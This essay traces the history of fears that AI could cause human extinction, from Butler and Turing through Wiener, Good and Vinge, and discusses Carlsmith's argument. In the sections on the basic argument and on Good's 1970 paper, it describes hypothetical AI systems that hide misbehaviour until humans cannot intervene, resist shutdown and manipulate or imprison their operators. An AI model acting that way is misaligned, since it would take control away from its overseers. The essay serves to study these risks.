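# AI extinction as a long-running fear: the history of the warnings and of their urgency

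## What it means to call AI extinction a long-running fear

AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence kills all humans. The worry that machines might outgrow human control is older than the electronic computer. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. The computer scientist Alan Turing took up the worry in 1951, when electronic computers were new. For most of the time since then, mainly specialists and science-fiction writers discussed it. It reached a wide public in 2023 and again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many commentators answered that this was an old fear and not a sudden emergency. They were right about the history, but what that history implies depends on which of several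 things they meant and on what exactly the earlier warnings were.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do most intellectual work at human level. Superintelligence is a machine far better than the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Definitions vary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set the bar for AGI at the level of the most competent humans, and suggest that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs. A machine that matches an average office worker and one that matches the best specialist in every field could arrive many years apart, so "AGI by 2030" means little unless the forecaster specifies which is meant, and forecasters often don't. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential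 risk from AI and found AGI "notoriously ill-defined" in them. Many of the papers invoked consciousness or self-awareness, which no performance test can establish.

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines able to design better machines improve themselves at a rising pace. Each generation of AI would help engineers build the next, and superintelligence might follow AGI before governments could adjust. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose objections Bareis and colleagues summarise, expects hardware limits and falling returns to research to slow any such process.

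Existential risk is wider than extinction risk because it also covers permanent ruin that humanity survives. The difference matters when people quote their P(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, puts his at roughly one in three, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), but that figure covers extinction "or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation", so a listener cannot tell how likely he thinks extinction itself is. He said the number was an intuition from experience, not the output of a formal model. Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND thinks such figures are "better understood as prophecies" than as forecasts because, as he explains in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), they all depend on untestable assumptions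 about how events would lead to extinction.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) defines control, a separate problem, as whether humans could contain or deactivate a system more capable than they are. The AI safety community is the loose network of researchers, institutes, funders and online forums (mainly LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum) that formed around catastrophic risk from AI.

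### The basic argument

The argument for extinction risk is that an AI system could become more capable than people, have goals that differ from ours, and be beyond our power to correct. Suppose a company builds a system that outperforms the best people at science, strategy, hacking and persuasion, and puts it in charge of a global manufacturing business. Engineers do not write the system's goals directly. They train it on data until it behaves well in tests, and the goal it learns may match theirs in the tests but diverge elsewhere. Suppose its owners wanted it to produce goods profitably without killing anyone, but it learned only to maximise output. More energy, computing power and freedom from interference would all raise output, and a shutdown would end it. The system would therefore have a reason to gather resources and stop its owners from switching it off, even though it has no malice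 and nobody asked it to seek power. When an aircraft design fails, engineers can study the wreck and fix the next model, but this system plans better than its engineers and can anticipate the repair, perhaps by behaving well until they can no longer intervene. After that nobody could reverse the mistake, and people could die simply because the system puts the land and energy they live on to another use.

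Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build systems that are highly capable, that plan, and that understand what power over humans would bring them.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
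4. Some of the deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage.
5. This will scale up until humanity is permanently powerless.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the probabilities multiply. Six premises at 80 per cent each would give the whole argument a probability of about 26 per cent. Carlsmith's own estimates came to roughly 5 per cent by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised this to more than 10 per cent.

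Critics have challenged every link in the argument. On capability, defenders often note that the fate of chimpanzees depends on humans because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith himself calls this suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and they did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will shape the systems they build. Critics also dispute the step from goals to power. The argument needs the claim that many kinds of agent would pursue their aims to a permanently catastrophic degree, which is much stronger than the claim that power would be useful to them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds significant obstacles to attempts to establish the stronger claim. In a leading theorem about power-seeking, "power" means the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent could want out of a selfless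 wish to help humanity.

Vermeer and his RAND colleagues studied three routes to extinction (nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate). They concluded that all three require human action and that anyone attempting them would face significant constraints, but they could not rule extinction out.

The argument depends mostly on its last link, the loss of the ability to correct mistakes. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who hold this view generally think that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment is irreversible. If they are wrong, the other links describe a damaging accident that people could still correct. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, humans could also lose control through disruption alone, without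 any machine gaining it.

### Three claims in one phrase

Within about ten days in September 2026, several writers replied that AI extinction is a long-running fear, a reply with no single originator. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) denied that AI reflected "a brand new fear". The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, called such concerns "hardly new". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, remarked that the public was hearing "(again)" that the problem was especially urgent now. The philosopher LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, said he had been debating the question since the 1980s. These writers agree more in wording than in position, and other people use the same wording to mean something else.

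When sceptics call AI extinction a long-running fear, they mean that earlier predictions of catastrophe were wrong. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI as "the latest in a series of panics", alongside a 1964 announcement in the *New Republic* that the world had entered an age of famine and claims from the early 1970s that the earth, which now holds eight billion people, could not sustain four billion. Mueller recalls a British prime minister who expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, and the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who in 1979 saw the world moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. These predictions concerned food, population and war. They are evidence of how readily people believe in catastrophe, but they leave open whether warnings about AI have a bad record of their own. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in The American Conservative,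 attributes its writer's scepticism about AI doom to growing up with nuclear drills and later living with climate deadlines, but adds that this scepticism is weakening.

Advocates use the same history to opposite effect, as evidence that serious people saw the danger early and the world ignored them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recounts that more than 30,000 people signed a letter demanding a pause, lawmakers drafted bills, and then "we moved on", while the AI safety researcher Nate Soares did not. Doyle, a British writer, lists earlier resignations from AI companies and argues that it is too easy to dismiss people with formidable credentials as doom-mongers. On this reading, an old warning is a reason for more alarm because the time to heed it has been running out. But credentials and persistence show only that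 capable people have long believed in the danger, and "ignored" overstates the world's response, since the warning led to draft laws.

Both camps may overstate how continuous the fear has been. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the slogans of successive periods: "AI is impossible" in 1972, "AI is just automation" in 1973, "AI will solve all problems" in 1999 and "AI may kill us all" only in 2014. Individuals gave such warnings much earlier, but for long stretches the main complaint about AI was that it did not work.

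A third group, who might be called gradualists, mean that the risk builds over years and calls for steady work, not crisis behaviour. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes two recent accounts of this kind, neither of which includes a particular day on which anyone could declare an emergency. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption to accumulate until society loses its resilience and collapses. Jan Kulveit and co-authors expect people to lose influence gradually as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.

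Jedlička doubts both accounts because they show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real populations reinterpret, organise and resist. He also thinks that the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause upheaval, as a rumour of insolvency can break a sound bank. That risk is a reason for calm. Slowness is a weaker reason, since the drift in Kulveit's account is effectively irreversible, and a slow process of that kind may call for vigorous action early on.

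### What each warning contains

Any warning of this kind can be divided into four parts: the mechanism feared, the date given, the action asked for and the reception. The mechanism is how machines would come to harm people. A dated warning gives a year or a span of years, so anyone can check it later, while an undated warning describes what would happen if such machines existed, without saying when. The action might be research, a law, a treaty or a halt. Reception covers who listened and what they did, and it can change while the content stays the same. For example, a one-in-ten chance of extinction sounds like a thought experiment among researchers, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that people outside the laboratories increasingly hear it as they would hear a head of safety at Boeing giving those odds before takeoff.

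A hypothetical case shows why it helps to keep the four separate. In 1990 an engineer inspects a dam and finds that its spillway, the channel that carries off floodwater, rests on soft rock. She warns that a large flood will cut through the rock and bring down the dam, and that this will happen by 2000. She recommends lining the channel with concrete. The owner declines, and the local paper calls her an alarmist. The 1990s are dry, and in 2001 the paper reports that the disaster she predicted did not happen. In 2012 a large flood cuts through the rock and destroys the dam.

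She was right about the mechanism but wrong about the date, because the date depended on the weather, which she couldn't predict any better than anyone else. The dry decade refuted her date without testing her mechanism. If three large floods had run down the spillway and left the rock intact, the paper would have had a good case against her. If the owner had poured the concrete in 1991, the dam would have survived 2012, and some people would have concluded that she had been wrong.

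Warnings about AI likewise have two parts, a mechanism and a date. The mechanism concerns what a superintelligence would do and the date concerns how fast research moves, so a person can judge one well and the other badly. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or refuted, but he wrote that his main arguments do not require the systems to arrive within any particular period. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects extinction by 2030 but says in the same essay that AI poses many real risks. Whether repeated missed dates should also lower trust in the mechanism is a separate dispute.

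### Imminence and urgency

A danger is imminent if it is near in time, and urgent if somebody needs to act on it now. If a danger is T years away and preparation takes P years, preparation has to begin within T − P years to be finished in time. A storm due in two days is imminent, but it is not yet urgent for a household that needs an hour to close its shutters. A danger forty years away is urgent today if the defence takes forty years to build.

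Much of the case for early work on alignment is a claim about P. Because the stake is extinction, researchers cannot rely on trial and error and must solve the problem before anyone trains a system that could cause it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes this point and adds that the solution may take many years of serial research, in which each step depends on the one before, so hiring more people at the end would not make up for a late start.

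Uncertainty about T shortens the schedule further. Suppose alignment needs fifteen years of work and a forecaster's best guess is that superintelligence is forty years away. If that guess is right, work could wait twenty-five years. But if she also sees a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence arrives within fifteen years, then even work begun today has a one-in-ten chance of finishing too late, and each year of delay raises that chance.

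Other writers see the distance of the threat as a reason to focus on other problems. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, worry that attention to extinction in the distant future may keep society from dealing with the disruption AI causes today. Bareis and colleagues add that political attention is limited, so attention to one imagined future comes at the expense of other problems. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, draws on Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting to argue that forecasts are useful up to about five years ahead and almost useless for policy much beyond that. If so, nobody knows T, so nobody can do the subtraction. Carlsmith has some sympathy with such doubts, but thinks that people who care about the future bet on it through their actions, whether or not they write down a forecast.

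A harder question for the early starters is whether early work helps. If researchers can learn how to align a superintelligence only by studying systems that already resemble one, work done long beforehand may achieve very little. Someone who gave the warning decades ahead could then have been right about the danger but had little to suggest doing about it. Carlsmith concedes part of the point about early work when he notes that timelines affect how much evidence present-day systems can provide about future risks.

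## Turing, Wiener and Good: the first warnings, 1951 to 1965

### Butler and the electronic brains

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler headed "Darwin among the Machines" and signed Cellarius. Butler applied the theory in Darwin's *Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He argued that machines were a kind of mechanical life, that people were breeding them to be ever more powerful and self-regulating, and that they would eventually supplant their breeders. He gave no date more precise than "in the course of ages". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger, quotes Butler's proposed remedy, which was to declare "war to the death" on machines at once and destroy every one of them.

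In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler imagined a country whose people had destroyed most of their machines in a revolution, and he spent three chapters on their reasons. Nobody could be sure how seriously he meant them. Some reviewers thought he was mocking Darwin, but Butler denied this and told Darwin that his target was a theologian's misuse of analogy. Butler was the first to recommend abolishing machines for the safety of the species, but he may have been showing how convincing a bad argument can sound. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill every human but one. People therefore knew the story of machines threatening humanity from satire and theatre before engineers built electronic computers.

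Newspapers took up the fear almost as soon as the public heard of the new machines. In October 1946 Viscount Mountbatten, a British naval commander, announced a "revolution of the mind" in a speech that papers around the world reported. He said some machines already had memory and that engineers were designing others that would exercise choice and judgement and play mediocre chess. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* collects the press reaction of the next few years. Newspapers warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". One writer thought humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products". When a pilot model of the ACE, a computer Turing designed, went on display, the press found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. Reporters did not explain how humans would die out,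 and they mixed this fear with a more ordinary one, that thinking machines would make many workers redundant.

*Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023), a study of Turing's humour, describes the quarrel that put Turing in the newspapers in June 1949. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had just lectured in London against the idea of thinking machines, and a reporter from *The Times* asked Turing, then at Manchester University, for a reply. Turing said he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and eventually compete on equal terms. He added that another machine would be the best judge of a sonnet written by a machine. Three days later *The Times* printed a letter from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, who urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He wrote of guarding against the machines' possible hostility,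 as Butler's Erewhonians had, and asked how far the country's rulers might come to share Turing's opinions. The *British Medical Journal* thought Turing had probably not meant his remark about sonnets very seriously, and readers have disagreed about his tone ever since.

### Turing's two talks

Turing made his strongest statements in two radio talks in 1951. The BBC broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?* on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July. His main aim in that talk was to show that it is reasonable to describe digital computers as brains. He gave the other, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on *The '51 Society*, a programme from the BBC's Manchester studio in which a panel of academics discussed a guest's presentation.

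The machines Turing had in mind would learn. In *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for the National Physical Laboratory, he had proposed starting with a blank machine and training it like a child. In the *Heretical Theory* talk, he assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and considered what would follow. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". Unlike mathematicians, whose successors have to start again at school, the machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, people should "expect the machines to take control", as they do in *Erewhon*.

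Turing gave reasons why the machines would become cleverer than people, but none for the last step, that the cleverer party would end up in charge. He did not say what the machines would want or what would happen to people afterwards, and neither passage mentions anyone dying. A reader who knows the modern argument can easily fill in the missing steps and credit them to Turing.

Turing discussed the same prospect more carefully in the May broadcast. He said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep it subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this to the danger of being overtaken by pigs or rats. Hardly anyone disputes that this could happen in theory, he said, but people no longer worry about it because they have lived with these animals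 for so long without seeing them grow much cleverer. They assume it would take at least several million years. Turing thought the danger from machines was much closer and said, "If it comes at all it will almost certainly be within the next millennium." He called it "remote but not astronomically remote", and said it was certainly a possible cause of anxiety.

In 1951 Turing told listeners that machines would overtake people within about a thousand years or probably never. That forecast would fit their doing so in 1990 or in 2900. It technically had a time limit, but no listener could live to check it. In 1952 he was more definite about a narrower question, saying it would be at least a hundred years before a machine passed his test for thinking, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation.

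### Whether Turing was joking

According to The Aperiodical, a mathematics site, no recording of Turing's voice survives, so anyone judging his tone has only the scripts and people's memories of him. His friend Robin Gandy recalled Turing reading aloud passages of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Another contemporary, Denis Williams, wrote that joking and seriousness were often closely mixed in Turing.

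Several scholars think Turing was mostly joking. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the vision of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who writes on Turing, described his response to panic about AI as gentle mockery with a serious edge. In the fullest version of this reading, published by Oxford University Press, Turing satirised the prophets of both doom and utopia and was "a voice of sanity" amid the hysteria of the 1940s. On this view, he signalled his irony to listeners by mentioning *Erewhon*, itself a satire, and confirmed it with his absurd references to pigs and rats.

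The scripts do not support the ironic reading. Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in the talk for *The '51 Society* and the pig and the rat in the May broadcast, but that reading joins lines from the two talks as if he had said them together. In the broadcast, he said that people are right not to lose sleep over pigs, because evolution is slow, but that machines are different because their development is not. He was contrasting the two fears, whereas ridicule would have meant treating them as equally foolish. The Oxford post also reports that he called the prospect "remote" but leaves out "not astronomically remote" and his remark about anxiety, which together reverse the impression.

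He had also raised the same idea in the 1948 report, which was not written to entertain. There he listed objections to intelligent machinery, and the first was people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. Those who did admit it, he wrote, all agreed that it would be very disagreeable. Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's writings and remarks every year from 1947 to 1951, which suggests that Turing meant it seriously. lukeprog's timeline lists the talk as a straightforward early statement of how machine intelligence could lead quickly to machine takeover.

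Turing meant the prediction, but he may not have meant it as an alarm. Gonçalves thinks that he was serious about the machines and was mocking the people who feared them, above all intellectuals who thought their cleverness entitled them to rank. In this reading, Turing rather looked forward to the change, because machines taught by individuals would spread power more widely. The *Heretical Theory* talk gives some support for this. Turing expected great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, and told them that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. But he also said in the broadcast that "we, as a species" should feel humbled, which includes everyone. The hope of spreading power is Gonçalves's reconstruction more than anything Turing said on air.

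Turing's conduct suggests that he was neither joking nor alarmed. His warning is the most famous of the early ones, yet he kept working towards the event he warned of, which he expected and found humbling. He called the objections to intelligent machines "purely emotional" and thought that building the machines would answer them better than argument could. He did not propose a halt, a law or research into keeping such machines safe.

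### Wiener and the wrong purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he lectured in Chicago to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the association's journal *Science* published an adapted version the following May. The article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), described how machines could do terrible harm without wanting to rule anyone, a possibility Turing had left out.

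Wiener began with a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People concluded from this that a machine must always remain under its maker's control, and so dismissed Butler. Wiener answered with the game of checkers (draughts). The simplest game-playing program scores each possible move by giving fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and makes the move with the highest score. A learning program also pauses from time to time to review its past games, works out which weights would have matched the wins better than the losses, and uses those weights when it resumes play. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, a checkers program could beat the person who had written it. The programmer had chosen the factors and the rule for adjusting their weights, but could not have foreseen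 the program's strategy.

Wiener accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might understand it too late because it works so much faster than they do. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly will hit a wall even if he understands how brakes work. A machine could pose this danger by being faster than its operators at its task, even if it were no more intelligent than they are.

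The power to switch a machine off is not enough either, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator without timely information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because his brain gets no signal about where his limbs are. Wiener's argument is a better answer to Turing's suggestion of turning off the power than the one Turing gave.

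Delay matters more when a machine isn't doing what its owner wants. Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. By the time the owner learns that the bottles aren't selling, he is six months late in stopping production, and the unsold stock bankrupts him. To use invented figures, a factory that makes 10,000 bottles a day would leave him with 1.8 million unwanted ones after 180 days, and one that works ten times as fast would leave him with 18 million. The damage is the machine's speed multiplied by the time people take to notice, so a faster machine is more dangerous unless people can also notice sooner.

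Wiener's most serious case was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that someone would use learning machines to decide when to press the button. The makers of such a machine would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. He drew the general lesson from "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in an accident at work. Wiener wrote that people who start a machine too fast and irrevocable to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

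Alignment researchers now describe their problem in much the same terms, and the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* notes the strong overlap. Wiener's version assumes less than the modern one. It involves no superintelligence and no machine that resists being stopped, and he expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time. It is also a less complete argument for extinction, because the harm is limited by what people have connected to the machine, so a badly programmed bottle factory ruins only one man.

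He gave no date. Friends of his thought machines would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make even that prediction himself. He asked only that scientists use their imagination to examine where new powers may lead, and not assume that the faster people use them, the better.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the checkers program that Wiener relied on. In September 1960 he published a refutation in *Science*, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer wrote. He said that anyone who believed otherwise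 must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

Samuel's reply answers Butler's fear of rebellious machines. Wiener had invited this reply by comparing machines to slaves, who cannot be both fully intelligent and fully obedient, and by writing that Butler's catastrophe was coming nearer. The reply would have been strong for the computers of 1960 if the danger were a machine that developed a will of its own and turned on its masters.

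Wiener's main argument survives Samuel's objection because it doesn't require machines to have a will of their own. In the bottle factory example, the machine does only what the owner asked, which is to maximize output, and he goes bankrupt. Samuel conceded most of what Wiener needed with his phrase about subsidiary intentions. A programmer can write every rule and still not know what follows from the rules, and Samuel had proof of this, since his own checkers program beat him. Wiener had set out in his opening paragraphs to reject the belief that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in, and Samuel repeated that belief without answering Wiener's objection.

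Samuel could have made the better argument that if every intention in the machine is the programmer's, then the remedy for a bad one is better programming, and people who warn of dangerous machines are looking in the wrong place. Wiener might have accepted this, since his own advice was to get the purpose right before starting. But Samuel wrote as if people could specify in advance what they wanted, while Wiener thought they would often get it wrong and find out too late to stop. Samuel's confidence also depended on programmers writing the rules, which they mostly do not do in a modern system that learns its goals from data.

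Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". When the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) replied that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. By Samuel's account, Wiener had been complacent in 1952 because he thought computers would always be far less complex than the brain. Samuel added that this gap had narrowed a great deal, though he thought Wiener's early conclusion was still valid. But if the gap was what made computers safe, its narrowing was a reason for less confidence.

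Twenty years without a disaster were weak evidence against Wiener's warning. He had given no date, and the warning applied only when people gave a fast machine a mistaken purpose and could not intervene, so computers that sorted payrolls under supervision did not test it.

### Good and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, when the two men talked about thinking machines. He was the first to argue in detail that machine intelligence could accelerate its own growth. lukeprog's timeline quotes a 1959 version of the argument, in which Good wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that it might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important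 thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a volume of scientific speculations, Good (1962) described how a highly intelligent machine might be built. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, one could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and with a little more, a baby Newton. People would educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected medicine to advance greatly from month to month after that, and he thought the machines might reduce human scientists to a supporting role.

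Good also thought that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, so people should let it improve itself instead. Rival machines might come into conflict, and he thought there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, the two machines could meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge. He added, "Oracles of the world unite!", and his tone, like Turing's, is hard to judge.

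The famous version came in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which Good had developed from talks in 1962 and 1963. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, which reproduces his note on the text, he finished the final version in May 1964. The argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
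2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than any that people could design.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

The first three steps are nearly true by definition, but the fourth is a claim about speed, which does not follow from the definition. If the first machine takes two years to design a successor twice as capable, and a designer twice as capable works twice as fast, then the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole series takes less than four years, however many generations there are. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the one before, the added difficulty cancels the added speed, and every generation takes two years. Good's reasoning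 is consistent with both cases, so "unquestionably" was too strong.

Good acknowledged in his 1962 essay that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. In a note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would become impossible to organise, as a business or a country can. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. Critics of the intelligence explosion still rely on objections like these.

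Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often leave out the condition, which Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI risk. Good apparently did not expect people to know how to control the machine, and hoped that it would tell them. But a machine that is not already docile may give an answer that suits it rather than an honest one, and the people asking may not be able to tell which kind of machine they have. They would need some control over it, or at least some way to check its answer, before its advice could be useful.

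Barrat also points to the paper's first sentence, in which Good wrote that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat connects this with nuclear arms, pollution and the other problems of the time, which Good thought only better thinking could solve. When Good called his remarks "very real and urgent", the urgent task was to build the machine, so his readers had as much reason to build it quickly as to fear it.

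In 1962 Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in 1978. He explained how he had estimated its cost (from the number of neurons in the brain) but not how he had chosen the year. In his 1965 paper he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. The forecasts are compatible, since a person whose best guess is 1978 should also think it likely by 2000. Neither came true. The 1978 guess was plainly wrong, but the later forecast is harder to judge, because "more probable than not" could mean 60 per cent, and events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance fail to happen four times in ten. Still, both dates were too early, and they were one man's guesses, made before Donald Michie polled other researchers.

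No ultraintelligent machine appeared in the period Good named, which counts against his judgement of how fast research would move. The failure is almost no evidence against his argument about what such a machine would do, because there was none to observe. It did show that the argument is little help in predicting when one would be built. The argument begins after somebody has built the first ultraintelligent machine, and Good offered only an optimistic sketch of how anyone would get that far.

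Good later changed his mind about the consequences of an intelligence explosion. After his death in 2009, his longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that his views had changed, but that she would have to look through his papers before she could say more. According to Barrat, Good came to suspect that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He had already named extermination as one possible outcome in 1959, but then he saw it as a risk of building a machine that humanity needed to survive. Now he thought it the likelier result. His later opinion is interesting because he had first argued the opposite, but his change of mind is not evidence about machines, and by then both of his dates had passed or nearly passed.

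### Why no movement followed

Turing wanted to build the machines, and Good wanted them built quickly. Wiener wanted scientists to think harder about consequences, which was good advice but gave nobody a specific task. None of the three had called for a movement. By 1965 they had proposed no legislation and no laboratory to fund, apart from Good's half-serious plan for a single machine under the United Nations.

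The public worried about automation as a threat to jobs. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes how the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay, while the union leader Walter Reuther pushed for a guaranteed annual wage so that employers would gain less by replacing workers with machines. Experts argued over whether automation or weak demand caused unemployment. *The Triple Revolution*, a manifesto signed by 34 prominent Americans, was mainly about automation and unemployment, and Modern Age, a conservative journal, counted more than five hundred newspapers and magazines that had covered it within a year. Union members were already losing work, and unions could bargain with employers over it, while the ultraintelligent machine was still hypothetical. Even in the volume that carried Good's 1962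 essay, the next contribution, by the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, treated automation as a problem of unemployment and proposed paying the unemployed so well that people would give up half their pay to have a job.

People who knew computers at first hand gave little support to the larger fear that machines would take over the world. Samuel, who had written the most impressive learning program of the day, said there was no danger. By the mid-1960s critics of the field were reporting signs of stagnation in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. A takeover was hard to fear when machines could not translate a page of Russian. Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) opened by observing that the notion of man-made devices destroying their makers had haunted the human race since it "emerged from the mists of time", and mentioned the sorcerer's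 apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. Burck was therefore already replying that the fear was old more than sixty years ago, before Good's paper was in print.

Researchers who took the danger seriously would also have struggled to know where to start. Nobody had a machine that could pursue a broad purpose well enough to show what happens when the purpose is wrong, though the checkers program came closest. Good's approach was to put off the work until the machine could help, and in 1982 he was still suggesting that people build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics. Some of the writing was also hard to find. Turing's 1948 report, which discussed rivals to human intellect, did not appear in print until 1968.

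Good eventually proposed an association to consider the possibility of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1970 paper, which lukeprog's timeline quotes at length, he wrote that even a small chance of one arriving soon deserved attention because the effects would be so enormous. He had also thought further about the off switch. The machine could recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed, and if necessary have them imprisoned. Good concluded that people had to watch the machines' motives, as they do with politicians. He hoped that the implications and safeguards would have been thoroughly discussed by 1980. A researcher who went back to the paper in 2012 believed that no published article had yet cited it for its discussion of superintelligence.

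## Vinge, Joy and Yudkowsky: near dates and a change of mind, 1993 to 2008

### Vinge's thirty years

By 1993 the first of Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine had passed without one, and the second was seven years away. That March, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, addressed a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would then stop working. He took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than people are the tools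 of rabbits. Turing had placed the danger somewhere in the next thousand years, and Vinge admitted that he would sometimes have been more comfortable if the Singularity were a thousand years away "instead of twenty".

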